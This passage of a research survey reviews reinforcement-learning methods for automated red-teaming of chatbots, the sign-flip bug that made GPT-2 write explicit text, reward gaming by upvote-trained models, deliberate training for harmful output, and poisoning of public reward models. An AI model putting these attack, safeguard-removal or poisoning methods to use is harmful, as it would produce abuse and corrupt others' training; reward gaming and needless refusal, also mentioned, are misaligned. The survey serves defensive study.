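An older system shows that a rewriter can keep the meaning of a text without a similarity reward. *Marsan at PAN 2024 TextDetox* (Najafi, Tavan and Colreavy, 2024) describes an entry to a public competition in rewriting toxic text. Its introduction mentions a reward based on similarity and toxicity, but the actual reward is a classifier's raw score for "non-toxic" minus a KL penalty, and the paper leaves a similarity reward to future work. Only the KL penalty protected the meaning, by keeping the model close to a version that had already learned from human rewrites.

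PPO with this reward improved the scores only slightly. On the English development set, non-toxicity rose from 0.796 to 0.808, similarity from 0.875 to 0.890 and the joint score from 0.518 to 0.541. The set has 400 comments, so the gain in non-toxicity is equivalent to about five more harmless rewrites. In the competition's final test, the system's automatic joint score was 0.504 in English and 0.508 in Russian. Human raters judged 100 texts in each language and gave the system 0.89 in English, ranking it second, and 0.70 in Russian, ranking it seventh.

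## How are models trained to find prompts that draw out toxic replies?

A chatbot that passes its ordinary tests may still answer an unusual question with an insult. Developers want to find such questions before users do, so they can fix the model. Human testers can look for them, but this is slow and expensive, and they miss some. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to do part of the searching.

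One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt, and the model under test, the target, replies. A classifier then scores the reply for toxicity, and that score is the attacker's reward. In the simplest version, training changes only the attacker and needs nothing from the target except its replies, so the method also works on a target whose parameters are secret.

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* that a developer who already has a classifier that recognises toxic replies could use it to filter them out instead of searching for prompts that produce them. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, answer that with a filter, the model may have to write several replies before one passes, and that sometimes none will. Finding these prompts in advance can also help a developer see what the failures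 have in common and correct the cause.

### The reward in the 2022 experiment

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) tested a DeepMind chatbot built on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher was also the attacker. The classifier was a smaller version of Gopher, fine-tuned on conversations in which people had tried to provoke chatbots. It estimated the probability *r* that a reply was offensive. Perspective did poorly at this task because it scored each reply without the conversation before it.

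The researchers first had the untrained attacker generate 500,000 questions to ask someone. Of these, 18,444 (about 3.7%) drew an offensive reply. They fine-tuned the attacker on those questions and then applied reinforcement learning with A2C (advantage actor-critic), which resembles PPO without the clipping. The reward was −log(1 − *r*) if the attacker's text contained a question mark, and −3 if it did not. Since −log(1 − *r*) is never negative, a text with a question mark always earned at least 3 points more than one without, even if the reply was polite.

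| Classifier's probability *r* | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 |

If the reward were just *r*, raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would add only 0.09. With the logarithm, it adds 2.3, as much as the whole rise from 0 to 0.9. The attacker's reward therefore keeps rising as the classifier's probability approaches 1, even if human readers would find the replies equally offensive.

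A KL penalty kept the attacker's outputs close to those of the model it started from. The training loss was α times the penalty plus (1 − α) times the A2C loss, with α set to 0.3, 0.35 or 0.4. At 0.3, the weakest penalty, over 40% of the attacker's questions drew an offensive reply, more than ten times the rate before training, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those written by paid human testers.

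These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would see an offensive reply, because the attacker chooses questions that provoke one. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 were missing from the human testers' data. One was a joke about dyslexic people that appears 546 times in Gopher's training text, where developers could delete it. About 36% of the human testers' questions were offensive themselves, compared with at most 19% of the attackers' questions after reinforcement learning and 2.3% of the untrained attacker's.

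### Why the questions converged

The "invisible" questions are an example of mode collapse, in which a trained model converges on a few near-identical outputs. Mode collapse matters more for testing than for most uses of reinforcement learning, because a developer who corrects the chatbot's answers about invisibility has dealt with only one weakness, and the 40% success rate doesn't reveal the others. The untrained attacker failed 96% of the time, but its 18,444 successes covered many more topics.

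The reward formula explains part of the collapse. Weighting the penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α is equivalent to the usual objective with β = α/(1 − α), or 0.43 for α = 0.3. The exact solution multiplies each question's original probability by exp(*R*/β), which is about 215 for a question whose reply scores 0.9 and about 46,000 for one whose reply scores 0.99. If the two questions were equally likely at the start, the second becomes 215 times as common as the first, although a tester would want to know about both. At α = 0.4 the ratio is 32. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that each question always gets the same score, but they show that a small change in the penalty can greatly affect variety.

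Sampling makes the problem worse because the attacker learns only from questions it has just written. If it finds one successful topic early, the update makes that topic more likely, so the topic fills more of the next batch and is reinforced more in the next update. The attacker eventually stops trying other topics, even those that would have worked equally well. Hong and colleagues note that neither the toxicity reward nor the KL penalty encourages the attacker to write anything new.

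The results of reinforcement learning also depend on how the attacker was fine-tuned beforehand. *No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Large as the attacker and BlenderBot as the target. The best attacker drew offensive replies 42.1% of the time after fine-tuning and 68.9% after reinforcement learning, compared with 1.7% for untrained prompting. After reinforcement learning, 83% of the attacker's questions contained the same sexual word, which was already common in its fine-tuning examples. Another attacker, fine-tuned on different examples, improved only from 3.7% to 4.2%. In this experiment, reinforcement learning mostly amplified what the attacker had already learned from fine-tuning.

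### Paying for novelty

Casper and colleagues added a reward for variety within each batch of prompts. They represented each prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and rewarded the attacker for large distances between the embeddings. With this reward, the attacker, GPT-2 Large, learned to draw toxic text from GPT-2 XL 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% when GPT-2 XL wrote without a prompt. Without it, the attacker's prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", and none of them produced toxic text, so in this experiment the reward was necessary for success as well as for variety. The 31% figure comes from two runs and uses a lenient standard, in which a toxicity score of 0.1 was enough to count as toxic.

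A batch can be varied and still be the same as the batch before it. Hong and colleagues therefore compared each prompt with all the earlier ones. Their attacker maximises the average of

*R*(*y*) − β · KL − λ₀ log π(*x*) + λ₁*B*₁(*x*) + λ₂*B*₂(*x*),

where *x* is the prompt, *y* is the target's reply and the λs are fixed weights. The term −log π(*x*), called an entropy bonus, is larger for prompts the attacker seldom writes. *B*₁ falls as a prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and *B*₂ falls as its embedding gets closer to theirs. A prompt that earned a large bonus the first time earns less when the attacker repeats it.

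The attacker was the smallest GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In one test, it added words to film reviews, which another GPT-2 then continued. The full method drew out about as much toxic text as plain reinforcement learning, but with far more varied prompts. Against models trained to follow instructions, its prompts were again more varied and also drew out more toxic text, probably because wider exploration found prompts that plain reinforcement learning missed. The entropy bonus alone did little. A stronger KL penalty or more random sampling also fell short of the full method, which suggests that the attacker needs a record of what it has already tried.

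Hong and colleagues also report better results than Casper's method. However, they describe that method as rewarding varied replies, while Casper and colleagues describe rewarding varied prompts, so the comparison may not have tested the original idea. Hong and colleagues' most striking result was a set of 196 prompts that they say drew toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat, a model with extensive safety training, but the published examples include a polite reply claiming that college football isn't a real activity.

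If the novelty reward depends on a prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts, an attacker can keep earning it by repeating one unusual prompt. Suppose the attacker has written 10,000 prompts and then finds one unlike the rest, which earns a high novelty reward. Each repetition adds one identical prompt to the history and raises the average similarity by at most 0.0001, so the attacker could repeat the prompt hundreds of times before the reward dropped noticeably. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures similarity only to the 16 nearest earlier prompts, so 16 repetitions are enough to remove the novelty reward.

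They also train their attacker to maximise variety on condition that the average toxicity score reaches a chosen threshold. The weight on toxicity rises during training when the average is below the threshold and falls when it is above, so once the condition is met, raising one reply's score from 0.83 to 0.96 brings no lasting benefit. The table compares the variety achieved by three methods at similar success rates against a GPT-2 model that follows instructions. Higher numbers mean more variety.

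| Method | Successful prompts | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.037 | 0.031 |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| *DiveR-CT* | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding novelty. *DiveR-CT* makes the wording of prompts clearly more varied, but its gain in variety of meaning is within the variation between runs. It also lets testers control the success rate by setting a threshold. Hong and colleagues' method, which uses fixed weights, succeeded much less often against stronger targets.

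### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, changed the training method instead of adding a bonus. They used a GFlowNet, short for generative flow network, which learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one prompt has a reward of 0.8 and another 0.4, the attacker should write them in a ratio of two to one, whereas a pure maximiser would always write the better one. The training error for a prompt *x* is

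(log *Z* + log π(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²,

where *Z* is a learned constant. The error is zero for every prompt only if π(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*. The reward multiplies a toxicity term by a term for how natural the prompt looks to the original language model.

Without a KL penalty, the optimal policy in reinforcement learning settles on a single best prompt, which Lee and colleagues argue is how most reinforcement learning ends up. With a penalty, the optimal policy spreads probability over many prompts, so the GFlowNet's practical advantage more likely comes from how it learns. Its error formula is valid for any prompt, including one written thousands of steps earlier, so it can keep training on stored prompts. PPO has to learn from recent samples and can forget what it found before.

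The GFlowNet alone struggled against targets with safety training. Few prompts earned much reward, and the balance between toxicity and naturalness was hard to set. Lee and colleagues therefore added a cheap second stage. They kept every sufficiently toxic and natural prompt found during training, went back to the original attacker, and fine-tuned it on all of these prompts equally. The table shows how often prompts from attackers trained against Gemma-2b-it drew toxic replies from that model and from three others:

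| Training method | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% | 0% | 90.8% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.6% | 5.2% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning | 85.2% | 27.4% | 52.0% | 66.6% |

The attacker trained with REINFORCE wrote practically the same prompt every time, so against any other model it succeeded either nearly always or almost never. Without the second stage, fine-tuning, the GFlowNet attacker did worse on Gemma-2b-it than an untrained attacker that had seen five examples, whose success rate was 18.3%. Much of the final result therefore depends on the fine-tuning, which relies on the prompts the GFlowNet found. PPO with novelty rewards also found no successful prompts when Lee and colleagues trained it against Llama-2-7b-chat. Hong and colleagues had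 reported 196 successes for the same model, but the two teams used different classifiers.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) still trains the attacker to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward, but it uses a contrastive version of the loss function.

### Separate goals and repeated attempts

A general toxicity score pays the same for any kind of toxic reply, so the attacker can settle on whichever kind is easiest to get. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, gave the attacker a different goal for each attempt. A language model wrote thousands of goals, each with a yes-or-no criterion for judging whether a reply met it. The reward was a product:

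*R* = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attempts × brevity.

Success was the average of two scores, one for meeting the specific criterion and one from OpenAI's moderation classifier. The example was a simple, usually ineffective prompt for the same goal. Keeping the attacker's prompts similar to the example kept prompts for different goals distinct. The prompts also had to be short, because the attacker could otherwise make them look more diverse by padding them with arbitrary text.

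The difference term applied when the attacker made several attempts at one goal, five in training and ten in testing. The attacker could see its earlier attempts, and the term reduced its reward for resembling the most similar one. Beutel and colleagues first removed the part of each embedding that described the goals, so the comparison mostly reflected the prompts' style. As a result, changing the topic but reusing the same trick no longer counted as variety.

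They tested the method against GPT-4 Turbo, with these results:

| Method | Success by the moderation score | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty rewards | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
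| The same, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Each of the attacker's new incentives made its attacks more varied but somewhat less successful. However, the attacks rarely drew out replies that met their specific goals. Judged by those criteria, the single-attempt version succeeded only 15% of the time and the versions with several attempts only 3%. Averaging the two success scores may have contributed to this, since an attacker could get half the maximum score from the moderation classifier alone. Multiplying them would have given a reply that missed its goal a score of zero, but early in training that might have left the attacker with hardly any reward to learn from.

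A newer system from NVIDIA uses only the goal-specific judgement. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) warn that an attacker rewarded by a broad safety classifier may learn to elicit only profanity. Their pipeline takes a goal in plain language, has a large model write a grading rubric for it, and trains an 8-billion-parameter attacker with GRPO. The reward is low for badly formatted output, slightly higher for a prompt that fails, and high for one that succeeds. The trained attacker also did better than the untrained one on goals it had never seen, where separate detectors determined success instead of the rubrics. Many of those goals concern malicious code or leaked data, so the result supports the method in general more than its use for eliciting toxic text.

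### Changing the target

Every method so far leaves the target as it was, so an easy weakness stays profitable throughout training. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, remove this incentive by repairing the target along the way:

1. The attacker searches for prompts that draw toxic replies, and the successful ones go into a permanent collection.
2. At regular intervals, the target learns to refuse the collected prompts, which then earn little reward.
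3. The attacker returns to its original state and starts again against the repaired target.

The method runs five rounds by default. The repairs added 78 minutes to a training run of about 22.5 hours. Combined with a GFlowNet, the method found prompts that the GFlowNet alone had missed. Yun and colleagues trained one copy of each target to refuse the prompts from *Active Attacks* and another to refuse those from the plain GFlowNet, then tried each set of prompts on the other copy. Prompts from *Active Attacks* got through 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the GFlowNet's. Yun and colleagues describe this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the 31% is the more useful figure, because a few more successes for the GFlowNet would greatly change the ratio.

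Repairing the target may not be enough if the attacker never starts afresh. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker with GRPO to get a small Microsoft model to carry out harmful requests. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Tava measured how much of the original distance between prompts for the same request remained:

| Condition | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
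|---|---|---|
| Target fixed | 50% | 52% |
| Target retrained after every second update | 89% | 55% |
| Target retrained, attacker's learning rate halved | 100% | 71% |

Retraining the target delayed the narrowing but didn't prevent it. The lower learning rate preserved more variety, partly because the attacker learned less. Its success rate ended at 53%, compared with 84% at the normal rate. Each condition had only one run, and the first two diverged before the target was first retrained, so some of the early difference is chance.

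The narrowing in Tava's runs seems to begin with the prompts that succeed. In three earlier runs, successful prompts were more similar to each other than the full set of prompts was at all 72 updates, including the first. In the first half of the new runs, a prompt was 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar earlier prompt had succeeded. Rewarding only success therefore pulls the attacker towards a range of prompts that is narrow from the start. Tava's attacker stayed in that range, while *Active Attacks* reset its attacker to its original state after each repair. The reset may explain why only Tava's attacker narrowed, but Tava's repairs were also much smaller, at about 12 training steps each.

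*TriPlay-RL* (2026) extends joint training to the classifier. The attacker receives a reward for the defender's bad replies and a penalty for a lack of diversity, while the classifier learns from labels chosen by majority vote.

### What diversity scores measure

Whether these methods have solved mode collapse depends on how researchers measure variety, and the common scores can disagree.

| Score | What it compares | Variety it can miss or overstate |
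|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Shared sequences of words | Counts one tactic in new words as variety |
| Embedding distance | Overall meaning | Can be high when all prompts seek the same kind of harm |
| Style distance | Embeddings with the goal removed | Ignores differences between goals |
| Category distance | The type of harm, according to a classifier | Ignores all differences within a type |

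Tava's experiment shows that word overlap can be a very misleading measure of how similar prompts are. Measured by three-word sequences, the distance between prompts stayed between 98% and 104% of its first measurement throughout training. But the distance between embeddings fell by almost half in two of the conditions, and by the end more than 80% of the prompts in those conditions began with the same four words. A shared opening barely affects the three-word measure. For example, two 50-word prompts with the same first four words and no other overlap share only 2 of their 94 different three-word sequences.

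Yun and colleagues found that the plain GFlowNet scored well on embedding distance even though its prompts concentrated on one kind of harm, such as invading somebody's privacy. They therefore introduced category distance, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories of a safety classifier. *Active Attacks* did much better than the older methods on this measure. For toxicity, however, category distance can be the wrong measure. An attacker that found a hundred unrelated ways to provoke hateful replies would score close to zero, because all its prompts would fall into the same category. It could raise its score by provoking other kinds of harmful replies, such as advice on burglary.

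Human inspection is still useful. Beutel and colleagues note that the prompts produced by novelty rewards looked fairly uniform to a reader, even though they scored high on automatic measures of diversity.

### Safety training on the discovered prompts

A more practical test of variety is whether training on the prompts helps a model resist attacks. Lee and colleagues took 1,024 prompts from each method, had Gemma-2b-it write refusals to them, and fine-tuned a separate version of the model on each set of prompts and refusals. The version trained on prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet best resisted attacks from the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other versions withstood attacks from the two-stage GFlowNet.

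Yun and colleagues repeated this procedure with four small targets. The table gives the average share of attacks, from all the methods together, that no longer drew a harmful reply:

| Source of the training prompts | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| No safety training | 39.6% |
| REINFORCE | 81.5% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 82.9% |
| GFlowNet | 91.0% |
| GFlowNet with *Active Attacks* | 99.7% |

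Even REINFORCE's repetitive prompts doubled the resistance of the models it had attacked. Much of the benefit therefore didn't require great variety. Variety mattered more when Yun and colleagues used prompts found on a 1.5-billion-parameter model to train other, mostly larger models. Llama-3.3-70B resisted 67% of attacks after training on REINFORCE's prompts, 71% with the GFlowNet's and 99% with those from *Active Attacks*. A developer could search for weaknesses on a small model and use the results to protect a larger one. Prompts that carry over between models also help people with bad intentions, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. About 65% of the prompts that their attacker learned against Llama-2-7b-chat also worked on GPT-4o.

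Zhao and colleagues ran a more independent test, using three public collections of harmful prompts that none of the competing methods had generated. Training on prompts from *DiveR-CT* gave the most resistance, followed by prompts from Hong and colleagues' method and then plain reinforcement learning. This order matches how varied each method's prompts were, though the target was a small GPT-2 model.

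All three teams report that safety training hardly changed the models' results on general benchmarks. These mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so a model could do well on them while refusing harmless questions on sensitive subjects. Safety training can cause such refusals, as when Qwen3-4B refused nearly everything because its reward counted only safety. Tava checked for unnecessary refusals, and the retrained target refused at most one more of 56 harmless requests than before, but those requests came from a general collection of instructions. A harder check would use harmless questions that resemble the attacks, because a model trained on attacks and refusals is most likely to get those wrong.

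## What happens when the reward favours toxic text?

Reinforcement learning trains a model to increase its reward, whatever that reward measures, so the methods that make a model less toxic can also make it more toxic. A coding error at OpenAI once had nearly this effect. A reward that ignores toxicity can have a similar effect, and some researchers reward toxic text on purpose, usually to get examples for training and testing classifiers. This section covers cases where training changes the model that writes the toxic text. It excludes models rewarded for writing test prompts that lead another model to produce toxic text.

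### A reversed sign at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful tone. The model read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more. Labellers picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and PPO trained GPT-2 to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty. When this worked as intended, labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time.

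OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a run in which a bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The researchers had introduced the bug while reorganising their code. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward favoured it. The model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening, though its English stayed fluent. OpenAI described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

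The objective shows why the text stayed fluent. For each text *y*, training normally raises

*R* = *r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

where *r* is the reward model's score and π₀ is the original model. According to Ziegler and colleagues, reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text. This makes sense if "the reward" means the whole of *R*. Reversing it gives

−*r*(*y*) + β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)],

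so the old penalty becomes a bonus for text that the original model finds unlikely. The best policy under this formula always writes the same text, the one with the highest value of −*r*(*y*) − β log π₀(*y*). Gibberish wins easily because π₀ gives it a minute probability. The second reversal, of the penalty's own sign, turns the bonus back into a deduction:

−*r*(*y*) − β log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

The exact solution is now proportional to π₀(*y*) · exp(−*r*(*y*)/β). This policy assigns high probability to texts with a low *r*, but only if the original model could plausibly have generated them.

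The table shows scores for three continuations, using β = 0.1 and invented values of *r*. The score is *r* + β log π₀ in the intended version of the code, and the other two versions change the signs. Each version favours the text with the highest score, shown in bold.

| Continuation | *r* | log π₀ | Intended | Whole reward reversed | Penalty reversed too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 1 | −40 | **−3** | 3 | −5 |
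| Sexually explicit | −3 | −45 | −7.5 | 7.5 | **−1.5** |
| Random tokens | 0 | −260 | −26 | **26** | −26 |

The log-probability of −260 is realistic. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so sequences of 24 tokens drawn at random have an average log-probability of −260 or lower.

OpenAI has never published the faulty code. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a video script by Jai and Writer, gives a similar reconstruction, in which deleting one minus sign reversed a variable that the code used in two places. That would explain how a single mistake caused both reversals, but it is still a guess.

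The labellers probably made the problem worse without knowing it. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that letting any labeller stop the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets any factory worker stop the production line, could have prevented the incident. This implies that labellers saw the output during the run. If all four continuations were explicit, picking the mildest would still have trained the reward model to score the others lower, and the reversed reward would then have favoured those.

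Sexually explicit text is not necessarily toxic in the sense of rude or disrespectful, but the same bug would affect a toxicity reward in the same way. In the earlier example of a model that writes toxic text 5% of the time, the correct reward with β = 0.2 lowers the rate to about 0.04%. Reversing both signs raises it to 89% instead. The run would produce a working model that writes abuse, rather than one that writes gibberish, which would be obviously broken and fairly harmless.

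### Training for upvotes

Even correct code can produce toxic text if the reward measures something other than toxicity. Snell and colleagues trained two versions of ILQL, their method for choosing tokens by Q-value, to write popular Reddit comments. A comment with a positive number of upvotes earned 10 points and any other comment earned 0. One version learned from real upvotes and the other from a classifier's predictions of them. OpenAI's toxicity filter then scored the output, with −5 again meaning moderately toxic.

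| Training goal | Predicted upvote score | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating Reddit comments | 4.87 | −3.51 |
| Low toxicity | 9.07 | 0.0 |
| Real upvotes | 9.83 | −5.00 |
| Predicted upvotes | 10.0 | −5.00 |

The two scores of −5.00 have a standard error of 0.00, so the filter must have rated essentially every comment as moderately toxic. A mixture of harmless and fully toxic comments could have the same average, but the individual scores would vary.

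This is weaker evidence than it looks that training for popularity makes a model toxic, because both versions wrote almost the same comment every time. Their entropy was at most 0.8 nats, equivalent to choosing between about two equally likely texts, while the model that imitated Reddit had an entropy of 128 nats. The 1,024 test comments therefore effectively tested only one or two comments from each version. Since the filter flagged 35% to 70% of the imitating model's comments, it would flag both of two randomly picked comments from that model 12% to 49% of the time.

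The filter may also have been wrong. Snell and colleagues note that many of the comments in the upvote experiments were short phrases such as "Yes" or "Thank you". If the filter misclassified one such phrase, it would have misclassified every copy. Their human ratings of toxicity cover only the models trained with the toxicity reward, so they can't show whether this happened.

The low-toxicity version shows that comments can be popular without being toxic. The upvote classifier predicted that about 91% of its comments would do well, compared with 49% of the imitating model's. The upvote reward didn't favour a harmless popular comment over a toxic one, so nothing in the training guarded against toxicity. How often such training leads to toxic text is unknown. A better test would use weaker guidance. At β = 1, the version trained on real upvotes still had an entropy of 39 nats and an upvote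 score of 6.29, but the published results don't include its toxicity.

### Toxic text on purpose

Toxicity classifiers need toxic examples to train on, but some kinds, such as threats, are rare, so researchers generate more. *ToxiGAN* (2026) presents a system that does this and is designed to keep the fragmented, ungrammatical style of real social media posts.

In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a language model with a reward for harmful text. The name refers to Constitutional AI, a method that uses written principles and feedback from an AI model to make a language model harmless. The reversed version starts from principles that describe harmful behaviour, including discriminatory abuse, illegal advice and deception. The researchers train a reward model on a larger model's rankings of responses, then use PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on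 the reward model's scores.

Optimising this reward without an added constraint made the text worse. The model kept returning to a few themes that the reward model scored highly, whatever the prompt was about. In one example, a request about a crime produced repetitive text about unrelated dangers.

Fang and colleagues trace the problem to an overconfident reward model. The model learned by comparing two responses, and it soon gave the preferred one a probability above 95%. A probability of 95% corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. Under the usual objective with β = 0.2, that difference multiplies the odds of one text over another by about 2.5 million. Any theme that the reward model associates with toxicity can then outweigh everything else, including relevance to the prompt.

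Fang and colleagues' remedy, probability clamping, limits how confident the reward model can become during training. If the limit were 60%, the reward difference for a pair would stop growing at about 0.4, and the same β would multiply the odds by only about 8. These smaller reward differences are a more likely reason for the improvement than the one Fang and colleagues give, which is that clamping keeps the training signal from vanishing. A hard limit has no gradient beyond it, so the reward model stops learning from a pair sooner than it would without clamping.

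The loss of coherence may have a second cause. The KL penalty in the paper's formula compares the model with the policy that wrote the current batch of text, not with the original model. If the code followed the formula, nothing limited how far the model could move from the original over many batches, and it would probably have lost some coherence even with a well-behaved reward model.

Clamping raised coherence from 2.82 to 3.24 on a scale from 1 to 5 without making the text less toxic. The paper's combined score, which weights toxicity at 70% and coherence at 30%, rose from 2.81 to 3.00, which implies that toxicity went from about 2.8 to about 2.9. The paper also reports that diversity rose by 43%, from 3.83 to 5.46, but it defines diversity as a number between 0 and 1, so it's unclear what these figures measure.

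"Collapse" may also be too strong a word for what happened without clamping, since the unclamped model's text still scored higher for coherence than the original model's. But the original model refused at least some of the requests, and the judge may have marked refusals down for not addressing the prompt. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama model ranked responses for training and scored the final results, so some of the gain may reflect that model's preferences. Fang and colleagues say a small group of experts confirmed the trends, but they give no figures.

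Their experiment also illustrates that reinforcement learning can help to remove the safeguards of a model whose weights are public.

### A reward model that prefers harm

Developers often download reward models from public collections, and tampering with one could affect every language model trained with it. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) tested how far the effects of a small amount of bad training would spread. They further trained two widely used reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical or financial questions. Each pair contained one sound answer and one plausible but harmful answer, with the harmful one labelled as better. As a control, they trained another copy on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer labelled as better.

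The table shows how often the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B then gave the harmful answer the higher score. The test pairs came from a different AI model than the training pairs, so the reward model couldn't succeed by recognising one generator's style.

| Additional training | Advice in the seven other domains | Open-ended questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.5% |
| Harmful medical advice | 86.0% | 16.9% |
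| Harmful financial advice | 97.3% | 36.9% |
| Polite medical advice | 7.7% | 0.1% |

The other domains included law, sport and home repairs. The effect was much weaker on open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. The reward model built on Qwen3 8B changed in the same way on the advice questions. Language models trained on the same pairs changed less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, favoured the harmful answer in 25% of pairs before training and in 54% to 71% afterwards.

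Someone running a routine quality check could easily miss the damage. On RewardBench 2, a standard test for reward models, the overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after the medical training and to 79.0 after the financial training. Both scores were higher than the untouched Qwen-based model's 77.9. Accuracy on the safety questions fell from 96.3% to 85.3% and 89.8% respectively, so the altered models still usually preferred safe answers there and had learned to prefer a particular kind of bad advice rather than harm in general.

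Puri and Prakash also looked at how the preference changed inside the model. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and the reward depends on the angle between this arrow and a fixed direction. In the original Llama-based model, the arrows for sound and harmful answers were about 28° apart. After any of the three kinds of training, including the harmless one, they were only about 4° apart. In the polite control, the average reward advantage of sound answers fell from 37 points to 3. Once the gap is this small, a slight rotation is enough to put harmful answers ahead, and only the harmful training caused such a rotation. Ten steps into a 63-step run, the arrows were already close together, but the reward model still preferred the sound answer in at least 92% of pairs.

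The study offers little direct evidence about toxic language, because the harmful answers were calm and confident and a toxicity classifier would probably pass them. The control is more relevant to toxicity rewards. Training for politeness alone raised the preference for harmful advice in other domains from 0% to 7.7%. Puri and Prakash suspect this happened because the politer answers were also vaguer, while the harmful answers tended to be reassuring. If so, a reward for politeness can slightly favour harmful advice that sounds kind.

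The experiments didn't include training a language model with the altered reward models, so the danger to language models trained this way is plausible but untested. Both reward models came from the same developer, and most of the results are based on a single run.

### Does better detection justify the risk?

A method for generating toxic text is dual-use, meaning it can serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. Researchers who publish such methods argue that defenders need examples of what they're trying to detect.

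The best evidence for this answer comes from *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2023). Wen, Ke and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make a language model produce more implicitly toxic text, which insults or demeans without openly abusive words and which classifiers often miss. They then retrained a classifier on an existing set of chatbot conversations plus 4,000 newly labelled responses, half from GPT-3.5 and half from their own model. The table shows the share of toxic responses that each classifier caught.

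| Classifier | Existing conversations | GPT-3.5 | Model trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing classifiers | 45–75% | 25–42% | 10–37% |
| Retrained without the reinforcement learning data | 76% | 80% | 72% |
| Retrained with all the new data | 78% | 82% | 79% |

The retrained classifier caught more than twice the share of the trained model's toxic responses that the best existing classifier caught. Most of this gain didn't depend on reinforcement learning. Training on the GPT-3.5 responses and the existing conversations raised the share to 72%, and adding the trained model's responses raised it by another 7 points, some of which may come from having a larger training set. These figures don't show how many harmless responses the classifier flagged. This matters because a classifier can catch more toxic text by flagging more text of every kind.

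Wen and colleagues acknowledge that others could use their method to produce more toxic text, but conclude that the work "creates more value than risks". Their results support the narrower claim that labelled examples of hard-to-detect text greatly improve a classifier. The case that the benefits outweigh the risks is weaker for the other systems. Fang and colleagues present theirs as a tool for defence, but they didn't systematically test whether its output makes any model safer.

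The added risk is also hard to measure. GPT-3.5 could already write toxic text that classifiers missed, so people who wanted such text in 2023 didn't need reinforcement learning. But a trained model makes it easier to produce in large quantities, and Wen and colleagues found that their training made the text harder to detect even for classifiers not used in the reward. Publishing a method can therefore help people evade classifiers that its developers never studied, while it helps defenders only if they retrain their classifiers.

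What researchers release matters as much as whether they do the research. Fang and colleagues withhold their large collections of toxic text and publish their method. This keeps abusive text out of circulation, but classifier developers need that text, and the method is more useful to someone who wants to produce new abuse. Giving vetted classifier developers access to labelled examples, while keeping the trained model and the details of its reward private, would retain most of the benefit that Wen and colleagues measured. Perspective's closure makes this access more valuable, because developers who switch to open classifiers can retrain them.

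## Which mistakes of toxicity classifiers pass into the trained model?

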